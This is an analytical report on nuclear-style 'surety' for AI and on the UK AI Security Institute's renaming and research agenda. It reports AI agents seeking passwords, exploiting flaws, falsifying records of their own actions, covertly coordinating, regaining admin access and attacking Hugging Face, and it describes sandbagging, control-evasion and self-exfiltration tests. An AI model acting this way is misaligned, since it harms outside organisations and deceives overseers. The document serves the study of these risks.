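Peercy looked at applying surety methods from nuclear weapons and reactor safety to "cognitive systems", meaning tools based on research into how people think. He presented the resulting list of risks as preliminary. *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, 2008) developed the idea. Sandia engineers have also proposed a version for AI. *A Surety Engineering Framework and Process* (Shaneyfelt, Feddema and James) applies surety to ethical, legal and social risks as well as technical ones. The term now covers legal battles and limits on research, which are far removed from warheads, and it is becoming as broad as "AI safety".

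Sandia has not settled on the word either. In the talk *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) used "trusted AI" and said that the nuclear weapons laboratories emphasise it.

When defence analysts write about "surety" and AI together, they usually mean the surety of nuclear weapons, with AI as a tool for increasing it. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists weapons surety among the areas in which AI might reduce nuclear risks, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also suggests that AI could improve it. The US military seems to have no established use of "surety" for the AI system itself.

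### What the idea would add

The best argument for borrowing from surety is that it makes authorisation a separate requirement. A weapon that works perfectly, harms only its target and has never left its guards' sight still fails that requirement if it is used without an authorised order. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a statement of which systems it may access, with a barrier that still works if the agent ignores the statement. Anthropic thinks a clear statement in the prompt of which systems were in scope would probably have been enough alone to keep its models off the internet.

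Weapon designers would trust the second half more, because a warhead's strong links stay shut without a signal from a person. The agents at OpenAI met no such barrier, since "GO" from another agent worked as well as "GO" from an employee. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is worth doing, but a weapon designer would want a lock that does not depend on the model's judgement.

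OpenAI's response in early July shows what can happen without surety's rule that officials weigh safety, security and control together. The security team found a break-in and competently fixed the security problem. Others in the company had already seen an agent using the message board, but the leaders of the response did not realize this was happening or understand what it meant. They restarted the tests without fixing the alignment problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

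Nuclear weapon designers also accept that a device should sometimes fail on purpose, as a weak link does in a fire. OpenAI's agents had no equivalent, and the company now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. However, an agent that gives up easily will also give up on hard tasks that it could have solved. Weapon designers faced the same trade-off between reliability and safety, and they wrote down how many duds they would accept.

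Such a rule guarantees little by itself. The Air Force had surety rules in 2007 and still flew six warheads across the country by mistake.

### Where the warhead comparison fails

A warhead has no aims, and neither do the fires and lightning that its strong links have to withstand. The locks that stop unauthorised people are designed for a thief outside the weapon, and inspectors do not have to check whether a warhead has falsified its own records. OpenAI's agents, however, searched for passwords, found flaws unknown to the software's makers, and tested ways of falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. As far as they could tell, all were small trials.

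A warhead also does not copy itself or pass on information. The Air Force could count the missiles at Minot and find out which were missing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models responsible and locked away their weights, but six days later it had to shut down another version it had missed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access, so removing the earlier agents would not have removed the keys they had found.

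The objection about ownership is weaker than it first appears, because the US government owns every American warhead but divides the responsibility. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the Department of Defense is responsible for complete weapons and the Department of Energy for the warheads, with Los Alamos and Livermore accountable for the nuclear explosives and Sandia for most of the remaining parts. But a single government can assign these duties and order the parties to cooperate. The Hugging Face attack reached its victim through OpenAI's network, another company's software, a cloud customer's account and the logins of careless users, and nobody was in charge of all of them. Anthropic's case involved only two parties at the start, and they still misunderstood each other about whether the machines were online.

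The last difficulty is numerical. Engineers can at least argue from a warhead's design that it meets its one-in-a-billion limit. OpenAI's one relevant measurement is that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public chatbot.

Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside company under the test settings, and one in 100,000 under the safer ones. (Both figures are invented.) In a run of 20,000 agents acting independently, the probability that at least one attacks would still be:

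1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

That is nearly one run in five, and assuming independence understates the likely damage. Of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. An agent's chance of attacking depends on what the others are doing, so a figure from agents working alone would be of little use in predicting what a crowd of them will do. The bound for the nuclear stockpile holds because each warhead's limit stays the same whatever happens to the one beside it.

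No AI company can yet offer the guarantee that the word "surety" implies. Developers could adopt the separate test of authorisation without using the word, and so avoid promising the public a level of certainty they cannot measure.

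## The UK renaming of February 2025

When the British government renamed its AI institute in February 2025, its press release listed only dangers from people who mean harm. That list left out incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out by agents that no criminal directed. In his Munich speech on the day of the renaming, Peter Kyle also warned about losing control of AI systems, so someone who read only one of the two texts could easily misjudge what the new name covered.

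### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit ended, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its other two jobs, looking for uses of AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities.

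The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It listed four subjects for early tests:

- abilities that could help people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons or run disinformation campaigns;
- effects on society, such as biased answers, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy;
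- the strength of the safeguards and cyber security around a model;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself.

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Kyle became Technology Secretary. The new government talked more about growth, and in January 2025 it published a plan for spreading AI through the economy.

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK and the United States declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter to another peer that July. The government did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's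 *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

Kyle announced the new name three days after the refusal in Paris.

### Three documents and a speech

The government explained the change in a press release on 14 February and in two documents on 24 February: a written statement to Parliament and a letter from Kyle to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee published the letter on 12 March (*Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

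All three documents name the same risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In each case a person uses AI to do harm. None of the three contains the phrase "loss of control", and the press release does not mention the idea in other words either.

The letter and the statement come closer to it, as both repeat the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves and say that the country must not ignore this danger. In the statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the institute "will be critical to this mission", which makes such risks part of its job. The letter to Onwurah does not include that sentence.

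The speech is much plainer. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He called losing oversight and control of advanced systems "catastrophic" and said it "must be avoided at all costs".

| | Press release | Munich speech | Letter | Written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
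| Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger from the models themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Losing control of AI | No | Yes | Not in those words | Not in those words |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside the focus | Outside the focus | Outside the focus | Not central to the work |

The omission in the press release led Meyer (2025) to write in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok". The article first appeared at 12:01 a.m. London time on the day of the speech. This was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle contradicted it in the speech.

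### New partners

Kyle also gave the institute new work on crime. Its new criminal misuse team was to look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would ban AI tools optimised for making such images. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces them online, had quadrupled in a year.

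The other partners came from defence and cyber security, and included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The defence laboratory was to help assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, which have both peaceful and military uses.

Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights. He said officials could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. The founding paper had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", but allowed secrecy where sharing would be unsafe. Nuclear specialists would recognise this as the difference between the "need to share" in safety and the "need to know" in security.

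### "Won't change" and "renewed focus"

Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he said that "this renewed focus" will protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. The press release also calls the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised", which are odd descriptions if the work is staying the same.

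Hogarth offered a way to reconcile the two claims when he said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle similarly told Parliament in the written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

This fits some of the 2023 programme well. Tests for help with weapons and cybercrime were already at the top of the list, and the founding paper said that only governments could do some of this work, because it requires very sensitive knowledge. Loss of control could also count as a threat to national security. The programme also covered biased answers and loss of privacy, which are much harder to describe as security problems. When Sunak founded the institute, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply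 concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Hogarth may have been right about where most of the institute's effort went, but its official remit had been wider than that focus. The institute changed when it gained a team for crime and gave up a subject its founders had assigned to it, even if most of its staff kept doing the same work.

The exclusion of "freedom of speech" is puzzling, because it was not among the four subjects of 2023. Ministers may have meant disinformation and manipulation, which were, but they did not say so in any of the documents. Commentators drew different conclusions. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, assumed that work on disinformation would end. Suzanne Button of Elastic, a software company, welcomed the new name partly because criminals were already using AI to spread misinformation,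 which she evidently expected the institute to address.

### The institute's earlier definitions

The founding paper ends with working definitions. It defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating "harms from AI", which may be "deliberate or accidental" and physical, psychological, social or economic. It defines AI security as protecting AI models and systems from attacks by malicious people who may disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The paper puts both within the institute's scope.

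Qi and colleagues found these definitions compatible with their own. The institute was more explicit about motive than they were, since its definition of "safety" specifically included deliberate harm. Similarly, nuclear safety as defined in the IAEA's joint glossary covers harmful radiation whatever the cause.

The new name does not use "security" in the institute's earlier sense. Under the definitions in the institute's 2023 paper, deliberate harms from AI are safety risks. These include all the risks that ministers gave as reasons for putting "security" in the name, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon, a fraudster's deepfake, a hacker's AI-written malware and an AI-made image of child abuse.

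In the 2023 sense of "security", an "AI Security Institute" would be a body that protects AI systems from thieves and saboteurs. The institute does some of this work, because the founding paper included tests of a model's cyber security. But cyber security is already the job of the National Cyber Security Centre, so a reader who knew the old definitions would have expected the renamed institute to do work close to that agency's.

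Jailbreaks fall between the two definitions. A person who tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions has attacked it, but has not necessarily stolen, damaged or disrupted anything. The founding paper avoided choosing between the definitions by putting safeguards under a joint heading, "system safety and security". Kyle said in Munich that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

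None of the three documents of February 2025 replaces the old definitions with a new one. They explain "security" only by example, in the phrase "serious AI risks with security implications" and the list of crimes that follows it. Officials are therefore free to add to the list, and critics have no definition to consult when they ask whether a particular danger is still within the remit.

### A clarification

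Kyle explained the change in an ITN interview that Brooksl reported, saying he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said that over six or seven months as a minister he had seen the institute study chemical, biological and radiological dangers in new models. In his speech he added that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do.

A government spokesperson took the same line in SC UK's *More Than a Name*, and said that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear".

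Bhatti supported Kyle's account in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, writing that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks, so renaming it "achieves little". She thought its work was too narrow under either name and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that taught organisations how to use the technology. Her support carries some weight because she had no wish to help Kyle.

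Kyle did not make the reasonable argument that "safety" was misleading. The founding paper says that the institute would never declare a system "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one, but people who saw "Safety Institute" on a report might well have assumed otherwise. "Security Institute" invites the same mistake, because the institute does not certify models as secure either.

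The new name did a poor job of clarifying the institute's work. The public associates "security" mostly with dangers from hostile people, but the institute also studies models that might escape human control. The change made the work on hostile people more visible and the work on loss of control less so.

### A narrowing

Most critics objected to what the institute was giving up. Birtwistle said in The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn public opinion against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that decisions about the data used to train AI would fall to the biggest internet companies.

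Birtwistle also said it was unclear who would now deal with bias. Meyer put that question to the government and had received no answer when his article appeared. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt the technology responsibly.

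This was a partial answer, because although those programmes may do useful work, neither the letter nor the statement says that they would test the newest models before release, which was the institute's particular strength. The letter does not say whose tests would find, for example, that a new model gives worse advice to women than to men.

The Center for AI Policy was more worried about malfunctions than about bias. It noted that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people would soon rely on such systems to run power grids, water supplies and financial markets. It wrote that American officials could copy the new name, provided that their institute went on studying technical faults as well as misuse.

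Kyle answered much of this in his speech when he said that the scientists would study threats to human control. But none of the February documents mentions ordinary accidents. A program that opens the wrong valve at a waterworks, for example, may cause a disaster without deceiving or escaping from anyone. In the nuclear industry, accidents of this sort would be the central subject of safety.

Some months later, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) examined how the institute's public wording had changed. "Societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", which Rachovitsa found obscure. References to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to "individual welfare" had been removed, and a phrase about keeping the public "safe and secure" had replaced "public accountability". These changes are better evidence of a narrowing than the new name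 is, because they are consistent and all concern the same kind of harm.

In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told a peer that the institute's subjects included "risks from autonomous systems" as well as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Rachovitsa therefore goes too far when she writes that the institute now deals only with security risks. She defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, which is close to the founding paper's definition and leaves out much of what the institute does.

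The news service MLex, by contrast, described a "broadened role" in *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), since the institute would study fraud and child abuse in addition to the more existential risks. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) MLex's account of what the institute had gained is compatible with Birtwistle's account of what it had lost.

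### A signal to Washington

Several writers thought the government wanted to please Donald Trump's new administration. Meyer wrote that the revised mission seemed to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with the president. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* suggested that the refusal in Paris and the renaming were hints that Britain would follow the American approach. Rachovitsa wrote that Britain had aligned its policy with the new American priorities.

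The timing supports them. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the Paris summit that week that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bias and freedom of speech, the subjects that Kyle ruled out, were also sensitive subjects for the Trump administration. In Munich, Kyle made a point of praising American companies for taking security risks seriously.

Downing Street denied that the US was the reason for its refusal to sign the declaration in Paris. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, citing Britain's national interest instead. He was talking about the declaration, three days before the renaming, so his denial covers the new name only by implication. Downing Street was not avoiding the word "safety" that week, since the spokesman also said that the government wanted safety "baked into AI from the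 outset".

The evidence of American influence is stronger for a different decision, the delay of the AI safety bill. The government had promised a law requiring AI companies to submit their most advanced models for testing, which they now do voluntarily, but by March 2025 the bill was late. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding it back to please Trump's administration. Onwurah said that her committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European rules. The department replied that it still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals.

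Onwurah asked about the bill, not the name. The case that the name was changed to please Washington rests on timing and vocabulary, and a domestic explanation fits both nearly as well. Labour had come to power promising growth. The press release had "unleash growth" in its title, and Kyle told his Munich audience that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". A minister who wanted voters and businesses to welcome AI had his own reasons to prefer a word that people associate with catching criminals. He may have wanted to please Washington too, but his warning about losing control of AI fits that motive poorly, since Vance's message in Paris was that people worried too much.

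### A turn towards defence

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards defence, and considered that turn dangerous in itself. AI models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit. If developers train them on secret information, an enemy may be able to extract it.

She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers, but she worried that officials working "under the banner of security" might examine the systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wrote that proper evaluation has to be independent of partnerships with industry.

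The documents only partly support her reading. They give the defence laboratory a role in assessing risks and do not mention putting AI into weapons or military planning. The connection with defence was not wholly new, because the founding paper had said the institute would draw on defence and national security specialists. Nothing in the February announcement shows that an arrangement for assessing the technology had turned into one for using it, though that can happen.

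Her point about industry is easier to illustrate. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could help public services, and quoted the company's chief executive. Although the release credits the agreement to the government's new Sovereign AI unit, it also renamed the body responsible for testing Anthropic's models. People would expect more separation between the regulator and the customer at a nuclear power station.

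### In Parliament since

Ministers have continued to use both words. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that safety in AI was very important and added, "That is why we formed the AI Security Institute" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A different political party had formed the institute, under another name. Vallance used "safety" for the purpose and "Security" for the name, and apparently saw no conflict between them.

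In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, said that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from "safety" to "growth", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked why they would not put safety duties into a proper AI bill. He also wanted a guarantee about the "AI growth lab", a scheme under which officials could modify regulations for companies trying out AI. Baroness Lloyd promised him that the lab would have safeguards for safety and fundamental rights. She did not respond to his remark about the name or explain why there was no bill.

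The AI Security Institute has since moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, in a reorganisation described in the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Its official page now gives its mission as equipping governments to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", in a sentence that uses neither "safety" nor "security".

The government has since taken up the idea that the press release left out. In October 2026, after the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments are meant to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as from attackers who use AI, and to ensure that serious incidents and near misses are reported. The government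 thus plans to use a security bill to introduce near-miss reporting, a long-standing practice in safety engineering.

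## What the UK institute worked on before and after

Peter Kyle promised that renaming the institute would not change its work. One way to check is to compare the institute's plans and publications from before and after the renaming, starting with its founding paper of November 2023. The nearest later equivalent is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the government released on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

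Most of the subjects in the 2023 document, including loss of control, also appear in the 2025 one. The institute added work on crime and on the effects of widespread AI use, and dropped bias. Both documents describe intentions, though, and the later one is incomplete. The institute wrote that its work was too sensitive to publish in full, and it gave no details of its work on chemistry and biology, for instance.

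### People and money

The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual accounts (DSIT, 2026). The press figure of nearly 100 total staff is therefore probably too low.

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. The extra £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026 equals nearly two years of that funding. They also promised £100 million in the same budget package for a separate national lab that will use AI to detect biological threats, The Straits Times reported. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*,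 an Associated Press report.

This growth makes Kyle's promise harder to test. As a hypothetical example, suppose that five of the 23 researchers in early 2024 worked on one subject, and that the same five still did in 2026. Their work would not have changed, but their share of the technical staff would have fallen from about 22% to 5% or less. The official totals do not break down staff or money by subject, so readers can see which subjects survived but not what share of the institute's resources each receives.

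### Added, kept and dropped

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Among the first tests | Cyber misuse; dual-use science | Kept |
| Safeguards on models | Tests of their limits | The same, plus poisoned data and hijacked agents | Kept and widened |
| Loss of control | Tests for deception and self-copying | Tests, plus research on control and alignment | Kept and widened |
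| Persuasion and manipulation | Under two headings | Human influence | Kept |
| Crime other than hacking | No heading of its own | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Jobs, markets, over-reliance, infrastructure | Not among the first tests | Societal resilience | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Tests and tools | No research area | Dropped |
| Privacy | A harm to test for | One mention, in a study of deception | Mostly dropped |
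| Public involvement in AI development | Possible tools | None | Dropped |

The intended audience changed too. In 2023 DSIT wanted the institute to share information with civil society and the broader public, and suggested a process for ordinary people to report harm from AI. In 2025 the institute put government first, and named its main partners as the rest of the British government, the US government and national security bodies. It still gives away many of its tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, its free software for testing models. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its tests. Outsiders can therefore often see how the institute tests models, but some of the results may reach only officials.

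### Was there any work on bias to drop?

The institute had at least planned to work on bias. Its founding paper listed bias among the subjects for early tests and proposed techniques for finding it in training data. The UK government cited those techniques as an example of the institute's tools when it launched the institute. In early 2024 Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, joined as research director to lead the work on societal impacts.

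The institute had a mandate, a proposed tool and a senior person in charge of the wider subject, but none of these is a finished test. It is uncertain how much testing for bias the staff had done by February 2025. Critics who mourned the loss of existing work were right that the institute had been given a mandate and then lost it, but they may have overestimated how much work there was.

Summerfield was still a research director in 2026, but the work on society had a different emphasis. The research area called societal resilience, which the institute described as new for 2025, covers the risks that appear when many people and businesses use AI at once. Researchers planned to collect data on who uses AI and for what, and to interview people in the sectors that affect daily life most. They wanted to model several large-scale risks, including:

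- people relying on AI too much;
- markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact;
- unreliable answers harming people's health;
- failures in critical infrastructure with AI built into it.

The last two are ordinary accidents, a category the government's February 2025 documents had left out. The agenda therefore largely addresses the Center for AI Policy's worry about technical faults, under a heading that contains neither "safety" nor "security".

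The institute also kept an interest in individual users, although Rachovitsa had found that references to "individual welfare" had disappeared from its public wording. It planned to study whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Such a study could show that a chatbot's career advice is bad on average, but it would show whether the advice is worse for women than for men only if the researchers compared the two groups, and the agenda does not commit them to doing so.

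An early institute survey of more than a thousand people found that most UK respondents wanted AI systems to disclose that they were not human. In June 2026 the institute published RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems disclose this when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. Institute staff also published a large study in the journal Science on how chatbots persuade people.

### Misalignment and loss of control

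In the 2023 paper, DSIT treated loss of control as a kind of accident and planned its tests to "avoid such accidents", which is safety work in the nuclear sense.

After the renaming, the institute did more work on the loss of human control over AI and called it security. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* includes developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among its "security risks". It also states that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. The day after the agenda came out, the institute's alignment team described its subject as AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own and "are not under human control". Ministers never defined "security" when they changed the name, and the researchers seem to have used that freedom to keep working on the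 same subject.

The institute mapped how a model might escape control, using methods that come partly from nuclear engineering and aviation. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between people and machines, including cases where no single part has broken. The institute then built tests for the abilities a model would need to escape. By May 2025 it had 50 tasks related to a model copying itself across the internet. In one, the model had to copy a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI model noticing.

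Tests like these can miss a model that hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute was particularly concerned about this, and one form it planned to study is a model that misbehaves too seldom for testers to notice. Suppose that a model does something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, at random, and testers give it 500 tasks. (Both figures are invented.) The probability that they see it happen even once is:

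1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Customers who then gave the model a million tasks would see the misbehaviour about 100 times. More testing would help if the misbehaviour were random, but a model that can recognise a test may behave perfectly in every test. The institute planned to study that as well.

The control team assumes that a model may be hostile and tries to limit the damage it can do. It built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that closely resemble the computer systems of AI companies. A model there has a legitimate task and may also have a secret one, such as leaking the weights or sabotaging safety research, while defenders try to catch it. The team is applying security researchers' worst-case method to what would be a safety problem in the nuclear vocabulary. It also planned to ask security specialists which defences against people work against AI agents too.

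A developer could use such exercises in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The institute sketched one for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims: the testers drew out the agent's full ability to leak data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer's predictions from the results are cautious. A nuclear operator makes a similar argument about a design basis accident. The first claim is the hardest to establish for an AI system because, unlike a reactor, it might hide what it can do from its testers.

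In the same agenda, the institute planned to test whether AI agents could coordinate secretly when developers had tried to stop them from communicating. This was more than a year before OpenAI's agents built their message boards and attacked Hugging Face. The institute had identified the danger correctly, which is a reasonable argument for the work, but this did not prevent the incident.

The alignment team studies how to build systems that do not attempt such things at all. It began with honesty, because an honest system could help researchers with the remaining problems, whereas a deceptive one might sabotage their work. The team looks for proofs of the form "if training has run its full course, the system will be honest", and then for evidence that training does run its full course. One of its methods is debate, in which AI systems argue and a less capable judge decides. A known weakness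 is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. Even a successful proof may hold only on average, so the system could still lie in a single answer.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays outsiders for such research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects must address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. The page offers funding for work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", so the institute uses both "safety" and "security" here for a danger that involves no human enemy.

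The institute says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants for research on solutions to AI risks. That figure covers all its grants and does not show the Alignment Project's share. Applications had closed by early 2026, and the institute expected to reopen them that summer.

In June 2026, after the renaming, the government told Parliament that the institute was looking closely at alignment, "and that is something we are supporting in particular", according to Parallel Parliament. This suggests that the government did not want the institute to deal only with criminals and terrorists.

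### The criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team was the most visible addition of February 2025, and by May it had a test of how AI models respond to requests for help with crime. The institute wrote the requests with other parts of government. Some were openly harmful, such as one for help embezzling money without a company's auditors noticing, while others might have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded the requests to make a larger set and put them to several models. Another model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one.

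A high share of substantial answers suggests that a model's refusals are weak, but not that criminals would gain much, since they might find the same advice online. The institute therefore planned further studies comparing people who use AI with people who use only internet search. It also acknowledged that the first tests covered only text and gave each model one chance to reply, whereas a determined criminal would keep asking. Child sexual abuse material, which ministers had emphasised in their announcement, was still an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring.

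The team's later output is harder to judge. The annual report's summary of the institute's year to March 2026 does not mention it, and criminal misuse is missing from the examples of research areas on the institute's website. Chemistry and biology are missing from those examples too, but they feature in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the omission doesn't mean work on crime stopped. Some of the results may also be unsuitable for publication because criminals could use them.

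### Recent tests and persuasion research

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, according to DIGIT. But a real intrusion involves a long series of tasks, so in 2025 the institute planned tests that link many tasks together in a realistic simulation of a company's network.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated network attack of this sort in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, the model's chance p of completing any one of them would satisfy:

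p³² = 0.3, so p ≈ 0.96

The model could therefore succeed at about 96% of the steps and still fail most of its attacks. A model that managed 98% would finish about 52% of its attempts, which helps explain why results on long tasks can improve suddenly. Ten attempts is also a very small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The test concerns security in the nuclear sense because it measures what a hostile person could do with the model. Defenders can use the result like a design basis threat, to understand what they may have to withstand. The test does not measure whether the model would attack anybody without being told to.

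The August test bears on that question. Its 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. At most about one run in six went wrong, since a single run may have produced several of the actions. If problems are classified by cause, this is a safety matter because no person intended the actions, although people can disagree, as in the Hugging Face case, about whether an AI agent's planning counts as intention. Calling the actions "unsanctioned" avoids that disagreement because the word concerns only permission, which surety adds to safety and security.

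The institute's research on persuasion fits neither nuclear term well. Persuading people is usually lawful, and a chatbot that does it well has not malfunctioned. The same ability would become a security matter if a fraudster used it, and a safety matter if a chatbot talked its users into something harmful without anyone intending it.

### How much the name explains

Besides being renamed, the institute grew to more than four times its early 2024 size, and the models it tested became far more capable. In the agenda, the institute attributed changes in its programme to shifts in AI and to "government and international priorities". Those priorities could have produced both the new name and the new programme, without either causing the other.

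The survival of a project also doesn't show what the institute would have funded under its old name, and there is no way to test this. Perhaps an AI Safety Institute would have built a large team to test for bias by 2026, or perhaps the same ministers would have ended that work without changing the name. The word "security" might instead have helped the institute win money and the trust of the intelligence services, and so protected misalignment research that a "safety" body would have had to cut.

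Other events since the renaming may have mattered more. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science department and moved the institute to the centre of government. The peer Lionel Tarassenko estimated that such reorganisations take 12 months, about three generations of advanced AI models, and asked ministers to make sure the institute kept up its momentum, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. American developers' models then became harder to obtain, and the institute cannot test a model for safety or security without access to it. The Indian Express reported that the institute, in a letter published in September, said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

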